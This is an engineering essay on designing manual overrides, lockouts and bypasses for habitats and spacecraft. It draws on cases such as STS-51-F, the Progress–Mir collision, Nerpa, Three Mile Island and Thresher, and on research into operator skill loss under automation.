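The reasoning about flight paths also applies to habitats. A panel that offers three ventilation plans is convenient, but the plans may fail if the software has incorrect data about which fans are working, so the crew also need to be able to set each fan individually.

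NASA states that manual control cannot be safe or accurate without tools that show status, feedback and direction, such as displays, video and windows, and it requires those tools to be tested in a cockpit. The spacecraft must also score 1 to 3 on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots rate how hard it is to make a vehicle do what they want.

That score applies only when no failure has degraded the flight controls. Bilimoria (2008) argues that good handling is even more important in an emergency, when a pilot abruptly goes from monitoring to flying. The two positions are hard to reconcile fully because some failures unavoidably make a spacecraft harder to fly. But a crew that has practised only with an undamaged vehicle will have to learn to fly a damaged one during the emergency.

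### The Artemis lunar landers

NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's Artemis Moon lander, a version of Starship, meets the manual control requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes a March report in which NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, described the risk as getting worse. The Inspector General warned that automation may become the only way to land if the two sides don't agree before the critical design review. Fixing that after the review would mean late design changes, so SpaceX might ask for a waiver to protect the schedule.

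NASA has waived the requirement before, for Crew Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that takes astronauts to the space station. But SpaceX had flown the cargo version for years before it carried people, and the lander will have no such record. According to ArcaMax, Crew Dragon has made all its station dockings autonomously, whereas Boeing's Starliner has manual control. Starliner's commander used it in June 2024 when thrusters failed on the approach to the station.

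According to ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*, the Inspector General also pointed out that astronauts used manual control on every Apollo landing. This shows that people can land on the Moon with 1960s computers, but not that they would do better than a modern computer.

Wood (2024), in *Overview of Human Research Program (HRP) Sponsored Sensorimotor Research*, warns that moving between levels of gravity can cause disorientation and impair fine hand control, so astronauts may fly worse than they did in the simulator. Starship's crew will also sit near the top of a 52-metre vehicle, where a window is unlikely to show much of the ground below the legs. Bailey, Neuhaus and Kramer (2025), in *Display Concept for Improved Spacecraft Handling Qualities During Lunar Landing*, address part of this problem with a display designed to make a lander easier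 to fly.

These are good reasons to let the computer land by default, but they do less to justify removing the override, because its value depends on how well the crew perform compared with automation that has already failed.

The dispute was still unresolved in May 2026, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*. Blue Origin, the other lander company, had not made its main decisions on manual control by March. NASA also hasn't decided which lander to use for the first landing, planned for early 2028. Creech's *NASA's Human Landing System* lists the vehicle as to be determined, and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported in October that the agency will wait for test results.

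### Changing hands without a jump

Even a sound override can do damage at the moment of transfer, because the person and the controller may want different things from the same actuator. A common type of controller calculates its output as:

output = K × error + I

Here the error is the difference between the reading and the target, K is a fixed multiplier, and I is a running total that grows while the error persists. Suppose the carbon dioxide target is 0.4 kPa, the reading is 0.6 kPa and K is 100 percentage points of fan speed per kilopascal. The first term is then 20 points. The crew have the fan in manual mode at 70%.

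If I has gone on growing in the background and reached 100, the controller will demand 120% when it takes over, and the fan will jump to its maximum. To prevent this, the software continually resets I while the fan is in manual:

I = manual output − K × error = 70 − 20 = 50

The controller then starts at 70% and adjusts from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. When switching from automatic to manual, the manual control should start from the controller's last output. A physical lever can't do that by itself, so the person has to match it to an indicator before switching.

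When the crew switch to manual control, a jump in fan speed does little harm, but one in ventilator pressure or in the angle of a submarine's planes could be serious. Starting manual control from the controller's last output prevents the jump. But if the crew are taking over because a faulty controller has ordered a steep dive, this preserves the dive, so an emergency override should go to a safe position instead.

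A smooth transfer is also easy to miss. In March 1994, the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 over Siberia let his teenage son sit at the controls. The boy pressed on the control wheel long enough to disconnect the autopilot from the ailerons, which bank the aircraft. The autopilot kept control of other functions. A light came on but no alarm sounded, and nobody noticed. The aircraft rolled into a steep bank, the crew lost control, and all 75 people on board died.

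A partial takeover like this one is the hardest kind to display. A single lamp marked "automatic" is misleading when a person is controlling two of the five fans. Each actuator needs its own indicator, driven by the position of the selector that connects it rather than by the last command. A sound should mark every change. Pilots also say "I have control" and wait for the other to confirm it, and a habitat crew could do the same.

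The system should return to automatic only when someone who has reason to think the fault has gone deliberately switches it back. A reading that comes back into range isn't enough, because a sensor with an intermittent fault can do that too. One good check is to run the controller for an hour with its output disconnected and compare that output with what the crew are doing. A separate alarm for bad air has to stay on while the crew are in manual, since they may fall asleep or become ill.

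### Backup modes in submarines

Navies publish few details about their newest boats, but the general arrangement on American submarines is well known. An automatic system can hold course and depth. In the normal manual mode, the operator selects an angle for the rudder or planes and a servo moves them to it. A backup mode bypasses the servo and gives the operator more direct control of the hydraulic valve. The planes keep moving as long as the operator holds the stick over, so the operator has to watch the angle and stop them. As a last resort, sailors beside the machinery can work the valves by hand while someone in the control room gives orders by telephone.

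Each step down needs less equipment but is slower and takes more work from the crew. When a boat is diving at speed, the crew hardly has time to send somebody aft.

None of these modes helps if the planes have jammed, since all of them move the same fins. The crew then have to rely on the propeller and the ballast tanks. Levers in the control room release high-pressure air into the tanks through valves that need no computer.

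The loss of USS Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, shaped much of the present design of this emergency blow. When investigators tested the air system of a sister boat, Tinosa, at the dockside, moisture in the expanding air froze on strainers in the pipes and blocked the flow in well under a minute. The override had worked in short tests, but it could not have worked for as long as the crew needed it.

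An emergency blow is also hard to reverse. In February 2001, USS Greeneville performed one to demonstrate it to civilian guests and surfaced under the Japanese training ship Ehime Maru, killing nine people. The override worked, but the officers had wrongly concluded from a hurried search that nothing was above them.

### Hardwired shutdown in nuclear plants

American nuclear reactors must have manual controls for starting the protective actions that automation normally starts. The standard, IEEE 603, calls for these controls to require few operator movements and rely on as little equipment as possible. Once a protective action begins, it runs to completion, and an operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal. If the protection system is digital, the regulator also expects manual controls and displays that are independent of the system's computers.

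An incident at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983 showed the value of giving manual control a separate path. Two circuit breakers fed the magnets that held up the control rods, and opening either would drop the rods and stop the reactor. The automatic signal arrived, but the mechanism that should have opened the breakers stuck in both. About 25 seconds later, the operators used the manual switch. The switch also energised a second coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not reach, and the reactor shut down.

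The same automatic failure had happened three days earlier. That time an operator pressed the manual switch so quickly that the staff didn't notice the automatic trip had failed. A quick override can hide a broken protection system, so somebody should check after every use whether the automation would have acted. The regulator later required plants like Salem to connect the automatic signal to the second coil too.

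### STS-51-F: inhibiting an engine shutdown

Space Shuttle Challenger lifted off on flight STS-51-F on 29 July 1985. Each main engine had two sensors measuring the temperature of the gas leaving its fuel pump's turbine, and a computer that shut the engine down if the readings passed a limit. According to Raumfahrt-History's *Limits to Inhibit*, one of the centre engine's sensors failed after 3 minutes 41 seconds. The other sensor's readings drifted upwards. The *STS 51 F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* puts the centre engine's shutdown at 5 minutes 43 seconds, when both readings were above the limit.

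The Shuttle was high and fast enough to continue to a lower orbit on two engines, and the crew burned off some manoeuvring propellant to reduce weight. Just after eight minutes, a sensor on the right engine also passed its limit. Jenny Howard, the controller in Houston responsible for the engines, told the crew to set the "limits" switch to "inhibit", which stopped the computers from shutting down an engine because of these readings. Challenger reached orbit and landed on 6 August after almost eight days. NASA Johnson Space Center's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) gave failed sensors, rather than a failed engine, as the probable cause of the first shutdown.

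The override was well designed in nearly every respect. It disabled one protective function and left the engine's ordinary control alone, so nobody had to run an engine by hand. It took one switch movement and was needed only for the rest of the climb. Howard also had evidence beyond the alarm, because the right engine's other sensor and remaining measurements were within limits and the centre engine had just shown the same pattern. The main weakness was that the expert was on the ground and the switch was in the cockpit, connected only by radio.

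Under the expected-cost rule, the same automatic shutdown could be reasonable at five minutes and unreasonable at eight. The first needless shutdown left the Shuttle in a lower orbit. Spacefacts' *Human Orbital Spaceflights* explains that a second could have forced an abort that ended in the loss of the Shuttle, which is about as bad as the explosion the limit was meant to prevent. F had therefore risen to roughly L. With the reliabilities assumed earlier for the leaking module, automatic action would then be justified only if the chance of a real emergency were at least about 70%, up from about 10%.

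The switch removed a serious risk, but nobody can be sure that it saved the mission, as people often say, because the right engine might have kept running without it. Spacefacts reports that the engine's second sensor read near the limit, while Raumfahrt-History reports that it stayed within the prescribed range. Inhibiting the limits also left the engines without automatic protection against real overheating, a risk that was worth taking for about a minute but would not have been for the whole climb.

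### Progress and Mir: control without information

On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station with two hand controllers. The ship normally docked automatically, but this was a test of the manual system, which Russia hoped to use in place of expensive automatic equipment. Mission controllers had turned off the radar that measured distance and closing speed because they suspected its signals had spoiled the television picture during a failed attempt in March.

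Tsibliyev had to judge the approach mainly from that picture. It came from a camera on the Progress, and Mir was hard to make out against the clouds. His crewmates looked for the ship through the windows with a hand-held rangefinder, but didn't see it until it was close. It was coming in too fast, and although Tsibliyev braked, it struck a solar panel and then the Spektr module at about 3 metres a second and punctured the hull. The crew had to disconnect and cut cables running through Spektr's hatch before they could seal off the module. All three survived.

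Simple geometry shows why the picture was such a poor substitute for radar. At distance d and closing speed v, the image of the station grows by a fraction v/d each second. At 1,000 metres and 3 metres a second that is 0.3% a second, and the image takes almost three minutes to double in size. At 90 metres it is more than 3% a second, which is easy to see. But a ship that can brake at 0.05 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for a craft of this kind, needs this distance to stop:

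v² / 2a = 3² / (2 × 0.05) = 90 metres

The danger becomes obvious at about the point where braking stops being enough.

Under NASA's current standard, Tsibliyev had manual control in the sense that he could steer the ship along any path its thrusters allowed, but he lacked the displays the standard requires for using that control safely. Months without docking practice probably made things worse, but practice could not have replaced the missing distance readings.

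Bayt now requires crews to be able to monitor an approaching uncrewed ship and command it, at a minimum, to stop, continue or break away. That would have helped only if somebody had known in time that the ship should break away. A better fallback would have been a path that misses the station unless the pilot has good range data and deliberately steers in. The habitat equivalent is an oxygen valve that a person can open by hand only in short bursts while the oxygen sensor is out of service.

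### Testing for a useless override

An override can look complete on a diagram and still fail for reasons that only a realistic test will reveal.

| Fault | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The same failure disables the controller and the override | Cut power to the controller and its network, then operate the override |
| The person can't act in time | Wake someone without warning, and time them from bunk to a measurable change in the air |
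| The control is out of reach or blocked | Reach and operate it in a mask and gloves, in the dark, with the hatches in their emergency positions |
| The automation works against the person | Hold the override while feeding the controller readings that would make it do the opposite |
| The software can refuse a valid takeover | Give the software false data about the situation, then ask for control |
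| The person can't see what is happening | Remove the main sensor and display, and ask the person to hold the air within limits using what is left |
| Control jumps at the transfer | Switch in both directions with the largest plausible mismatch, and record the actuator's movement |
| Nobody is sure who has control | Freeze a simulation at random moments and ask each crew member who or what controls each function |
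| The override works only briefly | Run it at full load for as long as the emergency would last |
| The actuator itself has jammed | Lock the actuator in its worst position and see whether any other means restores the function |
| The crew forget that it is on | Leave it on at the end of a shift and see how long the next shift takes to find it |
| It hides a failed protection system | After each use, check the log to see whether the automatic action would have worked |

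## Designing lockouts and controlling who may bypass them

A lockout stops a person or a machine from giving a command while a stated condition holds. It can keep people from manually overriding the automation with a dangerous command, or keep the automation from running equipment while someone has their hands in it. Any lockout can also block a command that somebody urgently needs, so the designer has to decide how strong to make it and who may bypass it.

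### Six kinds of barrier

An airlock has a valve that vents its air to vacuum. Any of several barriers could keep people from opening it at the wrong moment.

| Barrier | How it works on the vent valve | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | A hinged cover sits over the switch | Anyone who means to lift it |
| Two-step arming | One switch arms the valve and another opens it | A habit of flicking both in one motion |
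| Permissive | The valve cannot start to open unless the inner hatch is shut | A false reading from the hatch sensor |
| Interlock | The valve closes again if the hatch seal starts to leak during venting | A false reading, which may also interrupt a proper venting |
| Two-person rule | Two people must press separate buttons within a few seconds | A second person who presses without looking |
| Latched protective action | Once low cabin pressure has closed the valve, it stays closed until someone resets it | A reset by someone who doesn't know why it closed |

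Engineers often use "permissive" and "interlock" interchangeably. Here, a permissive checks a condition before an action starts, while an interlock goes on checking it.

Guards and arming switches mainly prevent slips, such as an elbow on the panel or a hand on the wrong switch. They do little to stop someone who has misunderstood the situation, who will lift the cover and operate both switches on purpose. A permissive can stop that person if its sensor works. A second person can too, but only by checking information the first person hasn't misread.

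Some barriers need no sensor. If the inner hatch opens into the cabin, air pressure holds it shut whenever the airlock is depressurised. A pressure difference of only 10 kPa pushes on a 0.8-square-metre hatch with 8,000 newtons, about the weight of 800 kg, which is too much for anyone to pull open. The same force can trap someone, so the hatch needs a small hand valve to equalise the pressure.

### One mistaken action, even after a failure

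Bayt requires a deep-space craft or habitat to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe. "Operator" covers anyone who commands the system during the mission, including ground controllers. An analysis of likely errors and hazards determines whether the design must tolerate more than one such action. The design must still tolerate one inadvertent action after any single system failure.

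The last condition is much harder to meet. Two-step arming on the vent valve satisfies the basic requirement, because one wrong switch does nothing. But if the arming relay welds closed, the valve stays armed and one wrong press opens it. The design needs another barrier that does not depend on the relay, such as a mechanical link to the hatch.

Shared causes weaken two-step arming, as they do a controller and its override. If a person gets each step wrong once in 1,000 times, and the errors are independent, both go wrong together with probability:

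0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million

Now suppose that 5% of errors have a cause that affects both steps, such as a wrong line in the procedure or a swapped label. Those errors alone give:

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or once in 20,000

The remaining independent errors add less than 2% to that. If the crew use the panel ten times a day, the valve opens wrongly about once every five and a half years instead of once every 274 years. With the relay welded closed, it opens wrongly about once every 100 days.

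A third switch on the same panel would barely help, since the wrong line in the procedure would cover it too. Making the steps depend on different information works better, for example by having the person read a number from a gauge beside the hatch and enter it at the panel. Cutting the shared errors from 5% to 1% lowers the rate to about one in 91,000.

Bayt also ranks the ways to manage human error, putting prevention first, then making errors less likely and letting people notice and correct them, then limiting the damage. For the vent valve, the cheapest way to limit damage may be to fit a smaller valve. By the leak formula used earlier, the pressure in a 6-cubic-metre airlock takes about 80 seconds to fall from sea level to 60 kPa through a 2-square-centimetre opening, but only 8 seconds through a 20-square-centimetre one, which barely leaves time to find the switch again.

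### Locking out the automation during repairs

People also need protection from equipment that software can start. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) describes such a safeguard for an experimental NASA plant that turned urine, wash water and condensation from breath into drinking water. Software ran the plant unattended around the clock from January 2001 to April 2002. But people still had to clear clogged tubes, recalibrate pressure sensors and replace worn membranes, and the software could undo their work or trigger a shutdown while they were doing it.

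The team therefore built a system of permissions:

1. A person requests permission for a particular job.
2. The software works out which of the plant's four subsystems the job will affect. It also compares the current state of eight valves and ten pumps with the state the job requires.
3. If nobody else holds an overlapping permission, the software grants the request and, if the person wants to go ahead, reconfigures the plant. It prompts the person to set any hand-operated valves and confirm each one, because those valves usually have no sensors.
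4. The person does the work and then gives the permission back.

Two permissions overlap if they cover the same subsystem, or if one covers the whole plant and the other covers any part of it. Flushing the membranes requires permission for only the membrane unit. Replacing them also means putting the units on either side on standby, so it requires permission for the whole plant, and nobody else can start work on the plant. The rule is cautious, but it needs only a crude model of the plant.

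A lockout on the machine can also bypass its protection. For example, when someone clears the biological reactor's tubes by hand, the pressure in them may leave its normal range, which would usually trigger an automatic shutdown. The software suspends these shutdowns until the person has finished.

The permissions coordinated people but did not physically restrain them, and Martin and colleagues admit that anybody could walk up and switch off a pump. The software also held no permissions of its own, so a person could unknowingly interfere with a critical operation. The team worried more about strict enforcement, because a routine job could then block an urgent one on a life-support system. When the software refused a request, it listed the conflicts, and a trained user could either go ahead anyway or ask the other person to stop. The team was still working on a formal override that would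 notify everyone affected.

That seems the right balance for a water plant, where a clash between two jobs usually wastes some water and time, but it isn't enough protection for someone whose hands are in a fan. In factories, the worker padlocks the machine's power switch off and keeps the key, so no software fault can restart it. A habitat should do the same, with a time limit. If four people are in the 18-cubic-metre compartment from the earlier example, a repairer who locks out its only fan has about 3 hours before carbon dioxide reaches 2 kPa.

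### Nerpa: who or what released the gas?

On 8 November 2008, the Russian nuclear submarine Nerpa was on sea trials in the Sea of Japan when its fire-extinguishing system filled the bow compartments with gas, although there was no fire. Twenty people died, 17 of them civilians. According to DW's *Naval Accident* (2008), 208 people were aboard, only 81 of them servicemen. The usual crew was 73.

The accounts of what triggered the release conflict:

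- **A sailor did it for no reason.** Prosecutors said this within days, and RFE/RL reported that the suspect had confessed. An anonymous source told the newspaper Kommersant that the sailor, Dmitry Grobov, had entered a false temperature and the system had reacted as programmed. Digges (2008), who relays this account, adds that someone had pencilled the access code on the equipment. In other Russian press reports, the control unit then displayed a request to release the gas, and Grobov approved it.
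- **A sailor made a mistake while following orders.** Former submariners told Kommersant that this was more likely, and that the officers had failed to supervise the work.
- **The equipment failed.** This was the defence of Grobov and the submarine's commander, Dmitry Lavrentyev, according to RTTNews' *Two Russians Face Retrial Over 2008 Nerpa Submarine Disaster*. Alexander Nikitin, a former submarine officer at the environmental group Bellona, thought it possible because seals and gaskets had aged during more than 15 years of construction.
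- **The automation responded to a cigarette.** Nikitin suggested this too, in Bellona (2008), since the system could act by itself on smoke.

In *Nerpa vs Chakra*, Koroliuk (2011) also blames the design. He says the system was the first on this class of submarine that could release gas without authorisation from the central control post, and that it sent a triple dose into one compartment. Koroliuk is a veteran submariner writing in the commander's defence, so his account warrants some caution. He also repeats colleagues' suspicions that Grobov confessed under pressure, and cites a newspaper report of a similar release later at the shipyard.

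A jury acquitted both men in September 2011. The Moscow Times' *Sailors Cleared in Nerpa Submarine Disaster* (2013) reports that the Supreme Court's military board overturned that verdict and that a second jury also acquitted them. According to TASS, the jurors agreed unanimously that the prosecution had not proved guilt, and the prosecutors planned to appeal. The verdicts weaken the first account but do not establish that the equipment failed.

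Accounts also differ on why so many people died. Survivors said the alarm sounded after the gas started to flow. According to Bellona (2011), a former naval medical officer alleged that the tanks held a lethal mixture of freon and an industrial solvent instead of pure freon. Former officers doubted there were enough breathing sets for everyone, although investigators said there were.

The design looks poor on any of these accounts. If Grobov entered a false temperature and then approved the release, his approval was not an independent check. Someone in the central post with a separate thermometer could have refused. A code written on the box does not restrict access, because anyone there can read it. If the equipment failed or reacted to smoke, a second person's approval might have helped, but only if the gas physically could not flow without it.

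An interlock that held back the gas until an alarm had sounded in the compartment for a minute or two, with a button there to cancel the release, would have helped in every case. Nikitin estimates that people have two to three minutes to start using breathing gear before the gas poisons them, and says that nobody could quickly stop a release once it had begun. The delay would let a real fire grow, but a needless release is so harmful that the delay is probably worth accepting wherever people sleep.

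### Three Mile Island: stopping a protective action

Without a lockout, people can also stop the action that is protecting them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open after a shutdown and water escaped from the reactor's cooling system. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to replace the water. A few minutes later, the operators shut down one pump and reduced the flow from the rest.

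They did so because their main guide to the amount of water was its level in a tank called the pressuriser, and that level was rising. Their training had stressed not to let the tank fill completely, because they could then easily overpressurise the system. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. A panel light also misled them about the relief valve, because it showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed. Nobody isolated the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

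A latch that kept the pumps at full flow would have prevented most of this damage, but it would also have stopped operators from preventing overfilling in other faults, including a false start of the pumps. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, set conditions for overriding the pumps instead of banning it. It told operators of similar reactors generally to leave the pumps running for at least 20 minutes and until the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. The temperature condition is a better test than the tank level because water that far below boiling cannot be filling the system with steam.

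### Thresher: protecting the reactor at the cost of propulsion

USS Thresher had two main ways to surface from its deep-dive test on 10 April 1963. One was to blow water out of the ballast tanks, which ice probably prevented, and the other was to drive upwards under power. The engines ran on steam from the reactor, and procedure required the crew to cut off steam to the engine room after an automatic reactor shutdown (a scram). Drawing steam from a shut-down reactor cools it quickly, which can strain the metal and complicate a restart, so the rule presumably protected the reactor.

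A reactor stays hot for some time after a scram. Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, testified that this heat could make enough steam to bring the submarine to the surface, according to a U.S. Naval Institute analysis of the declassified inquiry. His organisation had already written a procedure for using the heat. The captain of the missile submarine George Washington gave standing orders to keep steam flowing after a scram when the boat was deep, and Rickover allowed this, according to another Institute article. The Navy approved the procedure for all its nuclear submarines only after Thresher sank.

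The rule and the unapproved alternative are documented, but their part in the sinking is inferred. Because the reactor's coolant pumps appeared to have stopped seven minutes before the hull collapsed, the court of inquiry thought the reactor had scrammed. No survivor or recording confirms that the crew then cut off the steam. That conclusion assumes they followed the procedure.

The initial cause of the accident is disputed. In an opinion reprinted by the U.S. Naval Institute, the court attributed the loss "in all probability" to flooding through an opening 2 to 5 inches wide, made worse by the loss of reactor power, inadequate procedures and the weak air system. The court had not seen photographs of the wreck, which searchers found the following year. USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* rejects the flooding theory, arguing from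 acoustic evidence that an electrical failure stopped the pumps and that no flooding occurred before the hull collapsed.

In the inquiry record released by the U.S. Navy, a shipyard officer testified that a 6-inch hole would match the known timing. The court had asked for a calculation that assumed flooding and fixed the time of collapse in advance, so the result shows how large a leak would have to be to fit that timing but is not evidence that a leak occurred.

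The steam rule matters most if the electrical explanation is right, because then the boat lost propulsion without a major leak, and a few minutes of steam might well have saved it. If there was a large hole in the engine room, the crew might not have been able to use the engines long enough to save the boat. Either way, the rule was badly matched to a deep submarine, because protecting the reactor was pointless if the boat sank.

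### Battle short

Navies let crews give up some protection of this kind. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for naval weapons-control technicians, describes a switch that keeps an overheating computer powered by bypassing the interlocks that would turn it off. Crews usually need the switch only in battle, when losing the computer may be worse than damaging it. Some computers also sound a horn when they are too hot.

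The switch is a good model for a habitat because someone has decided in advance to sacrifice the machine if necessary to preserve its function. If the last working fan overheats, the crew may reasonably prefer burning out its motor to losing circulation. But a burning motor also threatens the crew, so the switch should bypass only the temperature trip and leave the smoke detector and overcurrent protection in service.

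### Managing a bypass

To bypass a lockout or an automatic protection is to disable it deliberately. Most bypasses are routine, because people need to test and repair protective equipment, and the main danger is that they forget to restore it. When the accident at Three Mile Island began, two valves in the backup water supply to the steam generators were closed, probably since a test two days earlier. The operators discovered this after eight minutes. A maintenance tag had hidden one indicator light. The delay probably made little difference to the outcome.

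After the accident, the NRC added a requirement for automatic indication of bypassed safety systems, but the principle was older. NRC's *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* traces the duty to show such bypasses in the control room to the standard IEEE 279.

The later nuclear standard, IEEE 603 (IEEE, 2009), covers operating and maintenance bypasses separately. An operating bypass is part of normal running. For example, a low-pressure trip has to be off during start-up, when the pressure is always low. The equipment must prevent an operating bypass unless conditions permit it. If they no longer do, the equipment must remove the bypass, restore the permitted conditions or start the protective action.

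A maintenance bypass takes equipment out of service for testing or repair, and the remaining equipment should still be able to do the job. Suppose any two of four sensors can trip a reactor. With one bypassed, the other three can still trip it even if one of them fails. If there were only two sensors and either could trip the reactor, bypassing one would leave no spare, so the work would have to be brief. When the NRC planned to adopt the 2009 edition of the standard, it proposed extra conditions on maintenance bypasses.

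IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic protection in chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, covers the same topics but puts more emphasis on what people do while the protection is off. The last column of the table is a suggestion for adapting both to a small crew.

| Question | US nuclear plants | Process plants | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | A senior licensed operator, under written procedures | A person authorised by the site's procedure; a key or password protects the switch | A second crew member for planned work; whoever is awake in an emergency |
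| How long may it last? | A limit in the plant's licence, often hours or days | A maximum set in advance | No longer than someone will stay awake to watch the reading |
| Who can see it? | The control room, continuously | Operators, through an alarm or procedure, and a log of every bypass | Everyone, on the display in each module |
| What replaces the protection? | The remaining channels | Measures justified beforehand, such as an operator watching a separate gauge beside a stop button | A person with a portable monitor and a working manual control |
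| How does it end? | A test, often with an independent check of valve positions | A test and an entry in the log | A test of the whole protective action, checked by someone who did not do the repair |

Short bypasses matter more than they seem to. Suppose a trip fails to work once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the crew bypass it for eight hours a month, or 1.1% of the time. Its average chance of being unavailable is then:

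0.011 + 0.989 × 0.001 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%

That is 12 times the original figure, so buying a more reliable trip would achieve almost nothing. If someone watches a gauge during the bypass and catches nine out of ten emergencies, the figure falls to about 0.2%. The calculation is optimistic because it treats emergencies as no more common during maintenance than at other times, even though maintenance causes some of them.

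### When a lockout should yield

The people inside a habitat will sometimes have a good reason to defeat a lockout, and they may have little time to argue about it. The designer can settle most cases beforehand by asking these questions in order:

1. **Is the lockout protecting someone who is working on the equipment?** If so, it yields only to that person, or to someone who has seen that they are clear.
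2. **How soon will the lockout cause harm if it stays?** If there is time to wake a colleague, call the ground or use another means, the crew should do that first.
3. **Does it protect people or only equipment?** If it protects only equipment, and the crew need the function to stay alive, one person may bypass it.
4. **If it protects people, is the danger real?** A separate gauge that contradicts the sensor is a good reason for a bypass.
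5. **If the danger is real, is obeying the lockout still worse?** This needs two people if a second is available and fit to judge. The crew should prefer an action they can stop.

Any bypass should apply to only one barrier, start a visible timer and trigger an audible announcement. As with NASA's override rule, it should not be allowed when making the change would itself be dangerous.

| Lockout | Situation | Decision |
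|---|---|---|
| Padlock on a scrubber fan | Carbon dioxide is rising and nobody can see the repairer | Find the repairer first; the crew have hours |
| Overheating trip on the only fan | Four people are asleep in the small compartment | Wake them and move them to a larger space; bypass the trip if they can't leave |
| Pressure permissive on a hatch | Smoke is spreading, the sensor shows vacuum on the far side and a mechanical gauge shows normal pressure | One person bypasses it |
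| Occupancy interlock on a vent to vacuum | The crew want to vent a burning module, but one person is missing | Keep it locked while closing the hatches and cutting power and oxygen |

The crew also have to be able to reach the bypass. Bayt requires emergency equipment to be readily accessible without tools, in the time the hazard allows, and to crew in spacesuits where they might need it. A key in a locker two modules away would fail that test, as would a two-person rule if a fire had left only one person conscious. To allow for a lone survivor, the panel could accept a second press from the same person after a 30-second delay, with an alarm sounding throughout so that anyone able to object can cancel the bypass.

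## Keeping people able to take over

A manual override or bypass is useful only if somebody in the habitat still knows how to do the machine's work. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that good automation leaves few people with that skill. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People learn to do both by running the process themselves, and they get little of that practice once it is automated.

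### What operators lose

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. According to Bainbridge, an expert who has only watched for a long time may become a beginner again, because timing and the feel for how much to adjust fade without use. If the readings then swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own corrections are too strong. People usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

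Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people remember little of what they have never applied. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day supervised automation well only because they had once run the same plants by hand. Later generations would lack that experience, as would a crew trained from the start on an automated habitat.

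Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation or spend time on it. In the example habitat, spending half an hour hardly matters when the scrubbers fail, because the crew have 16 hours, but it would use up most of the 40 minutes that a hole of 1 square centimetre allows.

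Watching the displays doesn't keep people ready to take over. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms therefore have to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless a manager was there.

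Much of this is reasoning from industrial experience, but experiments can test the claims that people control a process worse after relying on automation and that they check the automation badly while it seems to be working.

### A simulated cabin

Psychologists have tested both claims with the Cabin Air Management System, desktop software that simulates a spacecraft's life support. It keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a fault occurs. Sauer (1997), in *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, describes early versions from the University of Hull in England, which students used in the laboratory and space crews used during mission simulations.

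Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a later version for the experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Each fault in it follows the same course:

1. One of nine possible faults, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, occurs in the oxygen or nitrogen system. An alarm lights up and a clock starts.
2. The operator looks for the cause by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each shows its reading for only ten seconds, so the software can log exactly what the person checked.
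3. The operator orders a repair, which takes a minute, and meanwhile controls the affected system by hand.
4. If the operator ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stays on and the manual work continues until they order the right one.

The operator must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. These side tasks measure how much attention the operator has to spare. An automated assistant can take over part of the main job. One version only diagnoses the fault, another also lists the actions to take, and a third carries out those actions as well.

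### When the assistant stops working

An early result went against what Bainbridge's argument would suggest. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, compared an assistant that gave a diagnosis and recommended actions with one that also carried out those actions unless the operator vetoed them. When the assistant failed completely, people who had used the more automatic version coped better. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses while it was still working.

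Manzey and colleagues caution that the veto version always waited a fixed time before acting. Its users gained nothing by approving quickly, so they may have used the wait to check. Participants were also still improving with practice, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

In their own first experiment, the most automatic assistant instead waited for the operator's approval. They trained 56 engineering students and split them into four groups of 14, and everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three groups each used one version of the assistant in the middle three blocks and worked by hand in the first and last.

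The assistants were useful while they worked. All three assisted groups diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91% for the manual group. Students whose assistant carried out the actions identified faults in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two assisted groups. The oxygen level also stayed out of range for less time in their group (103 seconds, compared with about 140).

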